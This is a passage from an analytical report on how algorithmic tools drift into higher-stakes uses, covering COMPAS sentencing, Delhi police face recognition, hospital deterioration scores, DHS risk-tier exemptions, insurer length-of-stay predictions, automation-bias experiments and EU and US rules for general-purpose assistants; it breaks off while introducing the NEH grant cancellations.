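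Wisconsin's Department of Corrections began including COMPAS results in the reports on defendants that it writes for judges before sentencing. A tool for managing people after sentencing could then influence the sentence, although nobody had changed the software.

ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (Angwin et al., 2016) describes the case of Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. Prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail. Judge James Babler saw Zilly's high COMPAS scores, rejected the deal and sentenced him to two years in state prison. At a hearing in 2013, Tim Brennan, who co-founded Northpointe and helped create COMPAS, testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. He said he had at first wanted to keep it out of the courts but had gradually softened. Babler then cut the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have imposed that term if he had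 never seen the score. This is unusually direct evidence of harm, because the judge himself put the tool's effect at about six months in prison.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the use of COMPAS scores at sentencing in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting and received six years in prison. COMPAS had rated him high-risk, and the judge mentioned this at sentencing. The corrections department had warned in its report that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether to imprison someone.

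Loomis argued that he could not challenge a secret formula and that the score described groups and gave little information about him as an individual. The court upheld the sentence, ruling that judges could consider COMPAS but could not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The court also ordered every report containing the scores to carry written warnings, including that COMPAS was developed for the corrections department's decisions after sentencing and that nobody had validated it on a Wisconsin population. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

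The ruling came close to a reclassification, since a court examined the new use and attached conditions to it. But judges had already been using the scores for years, and the court let them continue before anyone had done the missing validation. Its main condition is also hard to enforce, because a judge who reads "high risk" and then chooses a long sentence can truthfully cite other reasons, as the judge in Loomis's case did when he said he would have imposed the same sentence anyway.

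The better-known dispute about COMPAS concerns race. ProPublica found that in Broward County, Florida, the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants as future reoffenders almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Those were pretrial scores, so the dispute is little help in understanding what changed when judges used COMPAS at sentencing.

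### Missing children and protesters in Delhi

The Delhi police acquired face-recognition software in 2018, while the Delhi High Court was hearing a case about missing children. The purpose given to the court was to compare photographs of missing children with those of children in care homes. India had no law that sorted AI systems by risk, so that purpose is the only baseline for judging later uses.

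The software did that job badly. In 2018 the police told the court that the software was accurate about 2% of the time. The following year the Ministry of Women and Child Development said that its accuracy was below 1% and that it could not reliably tell boys from girls.

In December 2019 large protests began against a new citizenship law that many Indians saw as discriminating against Muslims. The *Indian Express* reported that month that the police had filmed protests, extracted faces from the footage and used the software to screen the crowd at a rally held by Prime Minister Narendra Modi. They wanted to keep out people they called habitual protesters and "rowdy elements". The police replied that religious profiling played no part in how they built their image sets.

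The use soon widened again. After deadly riots in north-east Delhi in February 2020, the home minister, Amit Shah, told parliament that face recognition had identified more than 1,100 people, and that investigators had fed it images from voter cards and driving licences. He defended the software by saying it did not take religion into account. His defence addressed deliberate bias but not error, which had been the problem in the search for children.

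In 2022 the police answered a right-to-information request from the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group. They said they treated a similarity score of 80% or more as a positive match. They did not explain why they had chosen 80%, and a similarity score is not the probability that two pictures show the same person. They added that they look for other evidence before acting. The next section, on advice, covers how well police keep such promises when a face-recognition "lead" ends in an arrest.

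Public records document the change of purpose in Delhi much better than its effects. The police have not published how many people the software wrongly identified at protests or after the riots. India has since passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023, but it lets the central government exempt state bodies.

### A deterioration score and COVID-19

Many American hospitals keep patient records in software from Epic Systems. One of its features, the Deterioration Index, uses vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' notes to give each patient a score from 0 to 100. A high score warns staff that a patient on an ordinary ward may soon need intensive care. Epic developed the index using data from patients treated before 2020, none of whom had COVID-19.

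In the spring of 2020, hospital wards filled with COVID-19 patients, some of whom got worse very quickly. In April, Casey Ross reported in the medical news outlet *STAT* that dozens of hospitals were using the index on these patients before they knew whether it worked for them. Most of the hospitals extended the index to the new patients without making a decision to do so, because the software was already scoring everyone on the ward. US law sorts medical devices into risk classes, but Epic had not put the index through that system.

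The score might not have meant the same thing for patients with COVID-19. Needing oxygen, for instance, might predict decline differently in COVID-19 than in ordinary pneumonia. *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients with COVID-19* (Singh et al., 2021) tested this on 392 COVID-19 admissions at the University of Michigan's hospital, 103 of which ended in intensive care, mechanical ventilation or death. In pairs of one patient who deteriorated and one who did not, the index gave the first a higher score 79% of the time.

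A hospital using the index has to choose a score at which to act. At a cut-off of 68.8, the index flagged 14% of patients, and 74% of those deteriorated, so a doctor could take a high score seriously. But it caught only 39% of all the patients who deteriorated, so a ward that relied on it as its only alarm would have missed about 60 of the 103. Singh and colleagues recommended independent testing of such models before hospitals use them widely on patients with the new disease.

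They did not show that the index harmed anyone, and it may have worked fairly well in its new use. When Byrd and colleagues (2023) tested it on a general population of patients at eight hospitals in the American Midwest, it ranked pairs of patients correctly 76% of the time, slightly less often than in the Michigan COVID-19 study. The hospitals and outcomes differed, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but they give no sign that the index failed on the new disease. Hospitals that relied on it in March 2020 could not have known how well it would work for COVID-19 patients.

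US health regulators required makers of certified records software to tell customers what a predictive tool is for and which uses are outside its scope. The requirement took effect in 2025, and at the end of that year the health department proposed to remove it.

### The four cases compared

| Case | Stated purpose | Later use | AI tier | Who moved it | Documented error or harm | Official response |
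|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile Fortify | Recording arrivals and departures | Identifying people on the street | High-impact, with safeguards unfinished | CBP and ICE | Two wrong results for one woman | No answer to senators by November 2025 |
| COMPAS | Treatment and supervision | Sentencing | None | Corrections staff and judges | About six extra months, by the judge's own estimate | Court allowed it with limits and warnings |
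| Delhi police | Finding missing children | Screening protesters, then riot inquiries | None | The police | Very low accuracy on children; errors at protests unknown | Police and minister defended it |
| Deterioration Index | Warning of decline in general patients | The same, for COVID-19 patients | None | Hospitals | Missed 61% of deteriorating patients at one cut-off; no proven injury | One hospital's researchers tested it |

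None of the four cases clearly shows a system's low-risk label becoming wrong as its use changed. Mobile Fortify had the right label, and the others had none. Under today's rules, some of the original uses might have been rated high-risk from the start. The EU's AI Act, for example, lists police face recognition as high-risk, so the Delhi software would probably have started in that tier. The cases are better evidence that organisations move tools without fresh checks than that risk tiers go out of date.

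COMPAS most closely resembles use creep. Its maker intended it for a narrower purpose, the stakes clearly rose, and for years nobody with authority reviewed the change.

### What case reports cannot show

Case reports cannot show how often tools are moved to new settings or new kinds of decisions, because nobody has counted the tools that kept their original use. DHS's inventory of more than 200 AI uses is the closest thing to a register, but each entry describes the current use and omits earlier purposes. Government auditors found in 2023 that most federal agencies' inventories were incomplete or inaccurate.

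These four cases also cannot show how often a move goes well. Three became public through a leak, a criminal appeal and a newspaper investigation, and people seldom leak or appeal when a tool works. The fourth comes from the Michigan researchers, who could have published a good result as easily as a bad one, and it is the only one with a measured error rate for the new use. A hospital that validated a score for new patients and found it reliable, but did not publish the result, would probably not appear in any list of use creep.

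For the same reason, the one well-documented misidentification by Mobile Fortify does not mean that the app is wrong only once in 100,000 scans. If officers misidentify someone and then release them, that person may never learn what name the phone displayed. The Oregon error became public because the woman became a plaintiff and officials had to testify.

Finally, we can rarely tell from a case report what would have happened without the tool. ICE might have arrested the same people after asking for papers, and the Delhi police might have picked out protesters by eye. Babler's estimate of six months is valuable because it describes the tool's effect on one defendant, though it relies on the judge's memory of his own reasoning.

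## Advice that comes to settle the decision

A judge who reads a COMPAS score still decides the sentence, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the scores on that understanding. Many low-risk ratings also assume that the software only assists and a person decides. This may be true when someone assigns the rating, but the person may later check the output less often, or managers may begin to penalise disagreement, until the advice settles most cases. The software, its users and its official description can all stay the same. Such a change leaves fewer traces than moving a tool from the border to the street, because nobody has to build or approve anything.

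Whether it amounts to use creep depends on where a rule draws the line between helping and deciding.

### The EU exemption for minor tasks

Under Article 6(3) of the EU's AI Act, a provider can exempt a system from the high-risk tier even though its purpose is on the Annex III list of sensitive uses. The system must pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) sets out the four conditions, of which the system has to meet at least one. Its intended task must be:

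- (a) a narrow procedural task;
- (b) improving the result of something a person has already completed;
- (c) detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it; or
- (d) preparing for an assessment that belongs to one of the listed uses.

The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly in its draft guidelines. Sorting school applications by the grade applied for counts as a procedural task under (a), but labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" does not, because it involves judging the material that a person will rely on. Under (b), a tool may make a finished text clearer but may not propose a substantially different result. Under (c), a tool may look for anomalies in a teacher's past grading only once the teacher has finished, and it cannot work out new grades itself.

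Condition (d) matters most for advice. The Commission would exempt a tool that shows a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions, because they are general information. A tool that recommends an outcome in a particular person's case is too close to the decision to count as preparation.

A system that meets one of the conditions is still high-risk if it profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things like their work performance, health, reliability or behaviour. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. The Commission gives the example of a tool that checks a firm's recruitment decisions for inconsistencies and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. That tool might satisfy (c), but it is not exempt, because it profiles the recruiters.

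Human involvement alone does not lower a system's risk tier. In the Commission's view, involving a person does not change a system's purpose, and high-risk systems must have human oversight anyway. The person's role can still be evidence that the system's own task is procedural or preparatory. For instance, a provider could point out that staff read every application in full, but it could not take a ranking tool out of the high-risk tier by requiring a manager's signature.

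The draft also covers providers who might split a system into parts that look harmless. If several linked AI systems together materially influence a decision about an individual, the Commission treats them as one system. It applies the same principle to AI agents that work through linked actions. Suppose one module extracts qualifications from CVs, another converts them into points and a third sorts the totals. The first module might qualify as procedural on its own, but not as part of this chain.

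The European Union left Article 6(3) unchanged when it amended the Act in 2026. The exemption depends on a tool's intended purpose, so a provider can honestly describe a tool as preparatory and sell it to an office whose staff later stop doing the assessment it was meant to prepare for. Regulators can overturn a provider's self-assessment, but the provider's original description may have been accurate.

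### The US "principal basis" test

US federal agencies have to consider how officials use an AI system's output, because memo M-25-21 classifies AI as high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis" for a significant decision or action. Under a footnote in the memo, AI can be part of a process in a high-impact category without being high-impact itself, if its output does not actually play that role.

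Kupor says his office would apply the test to hiring by looking at what actually justifies the decision, whatever the formal procedure. An official may use an AI summary of an application if the summary refers back to the documents and the official reviews the whole package and would reach the same result from the documents alone. If officials in practice approve the AI's output without that review, the use is high-impact, even if the procedure includes a review step.

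Under Kupor's guidance, even scoring and ranking can fall outside the high-impact tier. Each score must be traceable to the agency's adopted criteria and the applicant's own answers, and an official must be able to check how the system produced it. The guidance is more lenient than the Commission's draft, under which a score or ranking is unlikely to count as a narrow procedural task. Kupor's approach reflects actual use better, but an agency can satisfy it on paper, because an official who glances at a score and then writes two sentences citing the CV leaves much the same record as one who read the CV first.

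Two US states have set different thresholds for how much a tool must influence a decision before their rules apply. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers a tool if its output is a more than trivial ("non-de minimis") factor in a consequential decision and affects the outcome, but not if someone uses it solely to summarise or organise information for human review. California's privacy regulations cover a tool that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* explains that this means using the tool's output to decide "without human involvement".

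The Colorado act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. Businesses in California must comply with that state's rules from the same day. California also has a new employment law, SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, it bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a person corroborate the result.

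The HR assistant from the earlier example shows how much these lines differ. The table covers its use by an employer in the EU, a US federal agency, and a business subject to the Colorado or California rules.

| What recruiters do | EU draft guidelines | US federal test | Colorado | California privacy rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read summaries and every CV | Exempt only if the summaries do not evaluate applicants | Generally not high-impact | Generally outside | Outside |
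| Get a ranking, but read every CV and can change the order | High-risk | Presumed high-impact, but the agency can rebut this | Covered if the ranking affects the outcome | Outside, if the review is real |
| Interview the top twelve and open no other CVs | High-risk | High-impact | Covered | Probably covered |

Creep is hardest to see in the middle row. Recruiters can move from there to the third row by skipping the CVs at the bottom of the list on a busy afternoon, then doing it again the next week. This changes nothing under the EU guidelines, because the ranking was already high-risk. But the use then meets the federal and Californian tests, which both depend on the quality of human review.

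### The 46 exemptions at Homeland Security

In the Department of Homeland Security's January 2026 inventory, FedScoop counted 51 active uses labelled high-impact, 108 labelled not high-impact, and 46 labelled "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". Officials rebutted the memo's presumption for these 46, many of them at CBP and ICE, mostly on the grounds that the AI played a supporting role.

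At most 97 uses were presumed high-impact, the 46 and the 51 combined, so the department rebutted the presumption in at least 47% of the cases where it applied. That share does not prove that any single determination was wrong, because the memo presumes whole categories, such as law enforcement, to be high-impact, and these are bound to include some clerical software. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, told FedScoop that the definition of high-impact sets a high bar. But the public entries are short and give outsiders little to check the determinations against.

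One of the 46 is ELITE (Enhanced Lead Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), which Palantir built for ICE. It uses generative AI to pull information from records such as warrants and criminal histories. According to the inventory, it is not high-impact because its outputs "are limited to normalized address data" and are not a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect individuals.

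404 Media described the tool differently in January 2026, drawing on a user guide and an ICE official's testimony in court. It reported that ELITE maps people ICE might deport, opens a file on each, and gives a confidence score for each address. Officers could use the map to find areas where many potential targets might live. On this account, ICE uses the addresses to help decide where to send its officers.

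Both descriptions may be accurate if the generative AI only extracts and tidies addresses and ordinary software draws the map. The department could also argue that an address does not establish anyone's immigration status, so officers still have to justify each arrest on other grounds. DHS did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment.

Its reasoning is still weak on one point. The federal test covers actions as well as decisions, and going to a particular house is an action that can affect the people inside, including people ICE was not looking for. If officers choose one house over another mainly because of its confidence score, the score looks like a principal basis for going there. A reviewer who judged linked parts together, as the Commission proposes for AI systems, would also look at the whole app before deciding its tier. If officers used the map this way from the start, the tool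 was misclassified. It would be use creep only if the tool began as a way to clean up addresses and officers later came to plan operations around it. The public record does not show which happened.

### A predicted length of stay

nH Predict is a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home. It compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with the records of about six million earlier patients. The company that owned it, naviHealth, became part of UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, in 2020. Insurers used the tool in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal health programme for older people. No AI risk tier applied to it.

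A forecast like this can help a family plan, but it can also become the date on which the insurer stops paying. In November 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported in *STAT* that UnitedHealth had set its staff a target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the number of days the algorithm predicted, down from 3% the year before. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the report is right, staff could hardly depart from the forecast without missing their target, although their formal role had not changed.

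That month the families of two dead patients sued the insurer in Minnesota. One of the patients was Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to the complaint, the insurer stopped paying for his care while his doctors still thought he needed it, and his family paid for the rest. The plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgment, that over 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal.

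People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the share of wrong denials among those who never appealed could be much lower than 90%. But when so few people appeal, an insurer has little reason to find out how many of its denials are wrong.

UnitedHealth answered that it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It described the tool as a guide that helps it tell families and care providers what help a patient may need, and said it bases coverage on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. The dispute is therefore largely about whether UnitedHealth treated the tool's output as advice or as the decision.

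In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims, mostly because federal Medicare law overrides state law on these matters. He let the two contract claims proceed because the insurer's plan documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. Without rewriting Medicare's rules, a court could examine whether the company kept that promise. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations are true. Patients filed a similar suit over nH Predict against another insurer, Humana, in December 2023.

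A Senate subcommittee's report, *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), gives some indirect evidence. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for requests for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while naviHealth took over more of the reviews. The rise fits the plaintiffs' account, but the company also changed other parts of its review process in those years, so the figures do not show how much of the rise was due to the algorithm.

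In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare told insurers that they may use an algorithm to help with coverage decisions, but that a predicted length of stay alone is not a sufficient reason to end care. Insurers must look at the individual patient's condition. Because the rule limits how much weight insurers can give the forecast, it would apply even if they came to rely on the forecast more heavily without any update to the software.

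### Leads that police treat as identifications

Police departments in the United States generally tell officers that a face-recognition match is only an investigative lead. Kashmir Hill's *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020), in the *New York Times*, describes a report that the Michigan State Police sent to Detroit detectives about a shoplifter on a surveillance video. The report carried a warning in bold capitals that the match was neither a positive identification nor probable cause for an arrest. It named Robert Williams, who was not the shoplifter. Detroit officers arrested him in front of his family in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours.

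Before the arrest, the officers had also put Williams's picture in a set of six and shown it to a security contractor, who had watched the video but had not seen the theft itself. She picked Williams. Her choice was not independent of the software's match. The software searches for the faces that most resemble the one in the video, so if it returns the wrong man, he probably looks like the thief. A person who compares the same video with the six photographs will probably choose him for the same reason.

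A later case in New York shows that a real eyewitness does not necessarily solve this problem. In 2025 police arrested Trevis Williams, who is not related to Robert, after a face-recognition search matched him and the victim picked him from a photo line-up. He was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described. Prosecutors later dropped the case. Unlike the line-up, a height check would have been independent of the match.

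MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer (2025), in the *Washington Post*'s *Arrested by AI*, looked for such shortcuts across the country. They found 23 police departments with detailed enough records on their use of face recognition. In 15 of these, officers had arrested people the software identified, with no independent evidence linking them to the crime. Some officers wrote about a match as if it were certain, and one report called it a "100% match".

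The figure shows that officers in most of these departments sometimes treated a match as enough for an arrest, despite the words "lead only" on the report. It counts departments, so one with a single such arrest counts the same as one with fifty. It does not show how often a lead ends this way, or how many of the arrested people were guilty. ICE went further than these departments when it told lawmakers that a Mobile Fortify match is "definitive".

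Detroit changed its police rules when it settled Robert Williams's lawsuit in 2024. Officers now need independent evidence before they arrest someone identified by face recognition, or by a photo line-up that follows directly from it. Such a rule addresses the weak point in both cases more directly than a warning label could, because a supervisor can check the file for that evidence.

### What experiments have found

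Court cases and news investigations tend to concern advice that people followed too readily. Experiments can show how adding advice affects ordinary decisions.

Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, asked 2,140 members of the public to act as officials. Some decided whether to release defendants before trial, and others decided on government loans. Part of each group saw an algorithm's numerical estimate of the risk, but no recommended decision. The estimates improved people's predictions, but they also changed the policy people applied by altering how much weight they gave to risk. In the pretrial setting, this raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan setting, it made people more cautious and cut the aid they granted by 8.3%.

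*No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), a newer study of hiring by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, found a larger effect. Its 528 participants chose between job candidates for 16 occupations, with or without simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with recommendations that showed no racial preference, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Some followed the recommendations even though they thought the recommendations were poor.

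Training does not reliably remove the effect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from a chatbot, which they were free to ignore. For half the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. These doctors had an average diagnostic score of 73%, compared with 85% for those who saw correct advice. The sample is small, though, and a written case gives a doctor fewer chances to notice an error than a patient does.

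Other studies found little or no effect. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) compared algorithmic advice with identical advice from a human expert in three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. This counts against the idea that officials defer to advice more when it comes from a computer, though both kinds of advice may have influenced them.

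The best evidence from a real office is a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which randomised whether the judge saw a risk score and its recommendation when deciding on bail in about 1,900 arrests. Imai and colleagues (2023) found that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. A later analysis of the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), found that the recommendations did not make decisions on cash bail more accurate. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that Kentucky judges changed their decisions after the state required them to consider risk scores in 2011, but then drifted back towards their old habits.

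Evidence on AI summaries is thinner. Alessa and colleagues (2025) showed 70 people either product reviews or a language model's summaries of them. Readers of the summaries said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for readers of the originals. A shopper has little reason to check a summary, so the effect might be smaller when an official decides someone's claim. The UK Home Office has tested summaries in asylum cases, where the stakes are much higher. In a pilot it reported in 2025, summaries of interviews saved caseworkers about 23 minutes per case, and the Home Office removed the 9% of summaries that were inaccurate or lacked references. These figures don't show whether the summaries changed any decisions, but caseworkers presumably saved some of that time by reading less of the transcript.

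The effects are generally larger in simulations than in the courts. Participants in an online experiment have no professional habits and answer to nobody, while a judge has experience and a reputation. But UnitedHealth's staff reportedly had a target of staying within 1% of the score, which the Dane County judge did not. How much weight people give the advice depends on their workload, incentives and habits as well as on the tool, so a provider cannot know it in advance, and an organisation has to measure it to avoid losing track of it later.

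### Measuring how far advice moves decisions

Organisations often report how frequently staff agree with a tool or override it. This rate is hard to interpret alone. If staff agree with a tool in 97% of cases, the tool may be deciding for them, or it may be reaching the conclusions they would have reached anyway. To tell which, an organisation needs to know how often staff would have reached the same conclusions without seeing the tool's output.

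Suppose reviewers decide 1,000 benefit claims without seeing the tool's recommendations, and their decisions match the recommendations in 800 cases. When reviewers can see the recommendations, the number of matches rises to 970. Some decisions may have moved away from the tool's answer, but the decisions that moved towards it must outnumber those by 170, so at least 170 outcomes changed.

The true number may be higher. Only 200 decisions differed from the tool's advice at first, so at most 200 can have moved towards it. If all 200 did, 30 others must have moved away to leave 970 matches. The total number of changed decisions is therefore between 170 and 230.

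In the same figures, reviewers working alone disagreed with the tool in 200 cases, and seeing its output removed a net 170 of these disagreements, or 85%. Across the whole office, 17% of outcomes changed, but when the reviewer and the tool would have disagreed about a claimant, the reviewer's view had only a small chance of prevailing.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The two sets of claims are comparable. The safest way to ensure this is to assign claims at random to reviewers who see the output and reviewers who do not.
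- The reviewers in the first set really decide alone. If they have used the tool for years, they may have absorbed its way of judging claims, and the measure will understate its influence.
- Both groups have the same time, information and instructions. Otherwise the difference may come from a heavier workload and not from the tool.
- The tool's recommendation for each claim is recorded in both groups, and it does not change in between.

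Chance also affects the estimate. With 1,000 randomly assigned claims in each group, the 95% margin of error is about 27 per thousand either way, so the data would fit a net shift of about 143 to 197 per thousand. With 100 claims in each group, the range would be roughly 80 to 260 per thousand, which is too wide to distinguish modest influence from heavy influence.

A large shift can improve decisions overall. If the tool was right in 130 of the 170 cases and the reviewers would have been right in the other 40, its advice corrected 130 decisions and made 40 wrong. The organisation might reasonably keep using it, but could no longer claim that the tool merely assists. The 40 people who got wrong decisions would have good reason to want the checks that come with a higher risk tier.

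None of the legal tests sets a numerical threshold, but the measure is relevant to most of them. Under the Commission's draft, a tool that does not materially influence decisions is one that has no impact on their substance or outcome, which is hard to claim after 170 changes. Kupor's guidance requires that an official would reach the same result from the source documents, but in this example officials would have reached a different result in at least 170 cases. Colorado's test also depends on whether the output affects the outcome. California's privacy rules are the exception, because they depend on what the reviewer does, and even a conscientious reviewer might be swayed.

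Summaries need a different test, because a summary usually contains no recommendation to compare with the decision. An organisation could give the same CVs to pairs of recruiters. In some pairs, both recruiters would read the full CVs, and in others, one would read only summaries. If the first group of pairs disagrees about 15 applicants in 100 and the second about 25, the summaries probably account for the extra ten. Without the first figure, the organisation might blame the summaries for all 25.

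Reviewers' decisions with and without the tool are easiest to compare before launch, when every reviewer still works without it. After a few years, some staff will never have decided a case without it, and the office may have cut the time per case because it expects the tool to help. The office can still withhold the output from a random sample of cases, but this will show what the tool adds for people already used to working with it.

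## General-purpose assistants used for consequential decisions

An organisation can compare decisions made with and without a tool only if it knows which decisions its staff use the tool for. With general-purpose assistants, it often does not know, because an employee can use the same ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot window to fix a spreadsheet formula and to ask which of two colleagues deserves a raise.

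### No starting point to measure from

The retailer in Schnurr's paper began using its hiring tool on its own staff. An auditor could have compared this new use with the purpose and accuracy the provider had documented for the conformity assessment.

A general-purpose assistant outside the high-risk tier has no record of an approved purpose or error rate, so an auditor who suspects drift has no baseline for comparison. The vendor may publish scores on tests of mathematics, coding or general knowledge, but these do not measure how often the assistant overlooks a foreign qualification in a CV. Schnurr concludes that the EU's rule on substantial modification, which compares a changed system with an assessed baseline, does not fit general-purpose systems neatly.

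He also notes that the provider of a high-risk system can strategically choose how broadly to define its purpose in the first assessment. A broad definition makes later changes less likely to require a new assessment. If a tool is sold for any task, no later use can fall outside its description.

An organisation can partly make up for a vendor's vague description of purpose by listing the uses it allows, as the IT department did in its inventory entry in the HR assistant example. An auditor can then compare current use with the list, unless the entry is as vague as the vendor's description, such as "general productivity". The list does not show whether the assistant performs the permitted tasks well.

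### Whose purpose counts

The EU's AI Act bases a system's risk tier on its intended purpose, but users of a general-purpose assistant choose its purpose with each request. Regulators and lawyers disagree about whether the provider's description or the user's choice should determine the tier.

#### The case for the provider's purpose

The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends. Following that definition, paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines treats high-risk uses as intended when a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude them, particularly if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The Commission would read the instructions, contracts, usage policy, sales materials and technical documentation together, so an exclusion that appears only in the terms of service would not be enough.

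One argument for this approach is that vendors profit from telling every department it can use the assistant. If a vague purpose kept the product in a low tier, the vendors with the widest markets would have the fewest duties. The vendor is also better placed to test the system, since it can run one set of checks for thousands of customers who cannot inspect the model.

Paragraph 12 of the draft uses foreseeability as evidence of what the provider intended, but the Act places reasonably foreseeable misuse outside a system's intended purpose. The Commission could reply that a use the provider invited is not misuse. That reply works for a vendor whose website shows the assistant shortlisting candidates, but it is less convincing for one that sells a capable product and never mentions hiring.

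The approach can also produce classifications that do not match how a system is used. Providers have to classify a system before it goes on sale, and the draft does not require anyone to be using it for a listed purpose, so an assistant could be high-risk even if no customer had ever screened applicants with it. But if a provider consistently excludes hiring, its product stays out of the high-risk tier even if customers routinely use it to screen applicants, unless a customer brings it in by changing its purpose.

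#### The case for the user's purpose

*EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), from the law firm DLA Piper, takes the view that the user decides what a general-purpose system does in a given case, so the user defines its intended purpose in regulatory terms and may take on the provider's duties. The next section covers the rule that can turn a deployer into a provider.

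The user knows things that the vendor cannot. An employer, for example, knows that a summary will decide who gets an interview, how many people will apply and whether anyone will check the originals. It can also stop using the assistant for that task without affecting the assistant's other users. The US federal memo and the Canadian directive follow similar logic by making the agency classify each use.

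BSA, the software industry's lobby group, argues in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) that providers may be unable to effectively control, or even see, what customers do with a general-purpose system, so the customer that chooses a high-risk use should be responsible for it. BSA's members would bear much of the cost if providers were responsible instead, but the point about visibility is sound. A vendor that respects its business customers' confidentiality may well not read their prompts.

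The weakness is in the legal text, which defines intended purpose in terms of the provider, not the user. DLA Piper accepts that paragraph 12 creates a presumption against broadly marketed systems and "may set a high bar" for providers who want to rebut it.

#### Would nearly every assistant become high-risk?

BSA objects that paragraphs 11, 12 and 90 of the draft together "effectively eliminate" the category of general-purpose AI systems. If broad marketing is enough to make a system high-risk, a product that most customers use to write emails could fall in that tier because it can also rank job applicants. That would defeat the purpose of the tiers, which is to concentrate scrutiny on a minority of uses. *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (Borak, 2026) reported the same worry from business groups more widely when the consultation closed in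 July 2026.

Under the draft, vendors can avoid the high-risk tier by excluding high-risk uses clearly and coherently in all their materials. The number of assistants in the tier would therefore depend on how many vendors are willing to stop promoting those uses. DLA Piper observes that many vendors advertise uses in recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. It is reasonable to make them choose between dropping the advertisements and accepting the tier. Vendors that have never promoted such uses have a better complaint, because the draft does not show how much exclusion is enough. BSA asks for worked examples and wants usage policies that providers actively enforce to count.

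*How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, an older article from CEE Legal Matters, considers the harder case of a vendor that forbids CV screening for everyone except a few valuable clients. The whole product might become high-risk, or only the version those clients use. The article suggests that one could treat the two versions as different systems with different purposes, and predicts that vendors will begin competing on what they allow as well as on performance. Customers who want to screen CVs would then tend to choose vendors that had accepted the duties for high-risk systems, which would be a good outcome provided the other vendors enforced their bans.

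The choice between the two readings also determines who must do the testing and documentation. If the assistant is already high-risk when the employer buys it, the vendor must do this work as the provider, and the employer has the lighter duties of a deployer. If it is not, an employer that uses it for recruitment may have to take on the provider's duties for a model it did not build. CDT Europe, a digital rights group, has asked the Commission to specify when that happens, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*.

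The user's purpose is a better guide to use creep than the vendor's description, because the purpose can change while the description stays the same. But there is still a strong case for giving the provider duties, because a customer who can record a change of use may not be able to test whether the assistant is fit for it.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In early April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship, museums and archives. Scholars and associations sued and obtained internal emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. The federal judge McMahon (2026) based the account in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* on this evidence.

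The cancellations followed presidential orders to end funding for "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI). NEH staff first rated the grants made under President Biden as having a high, medium, low or no connection to DEI and related subjects. Two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House cost-cutting body, then took over. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before.

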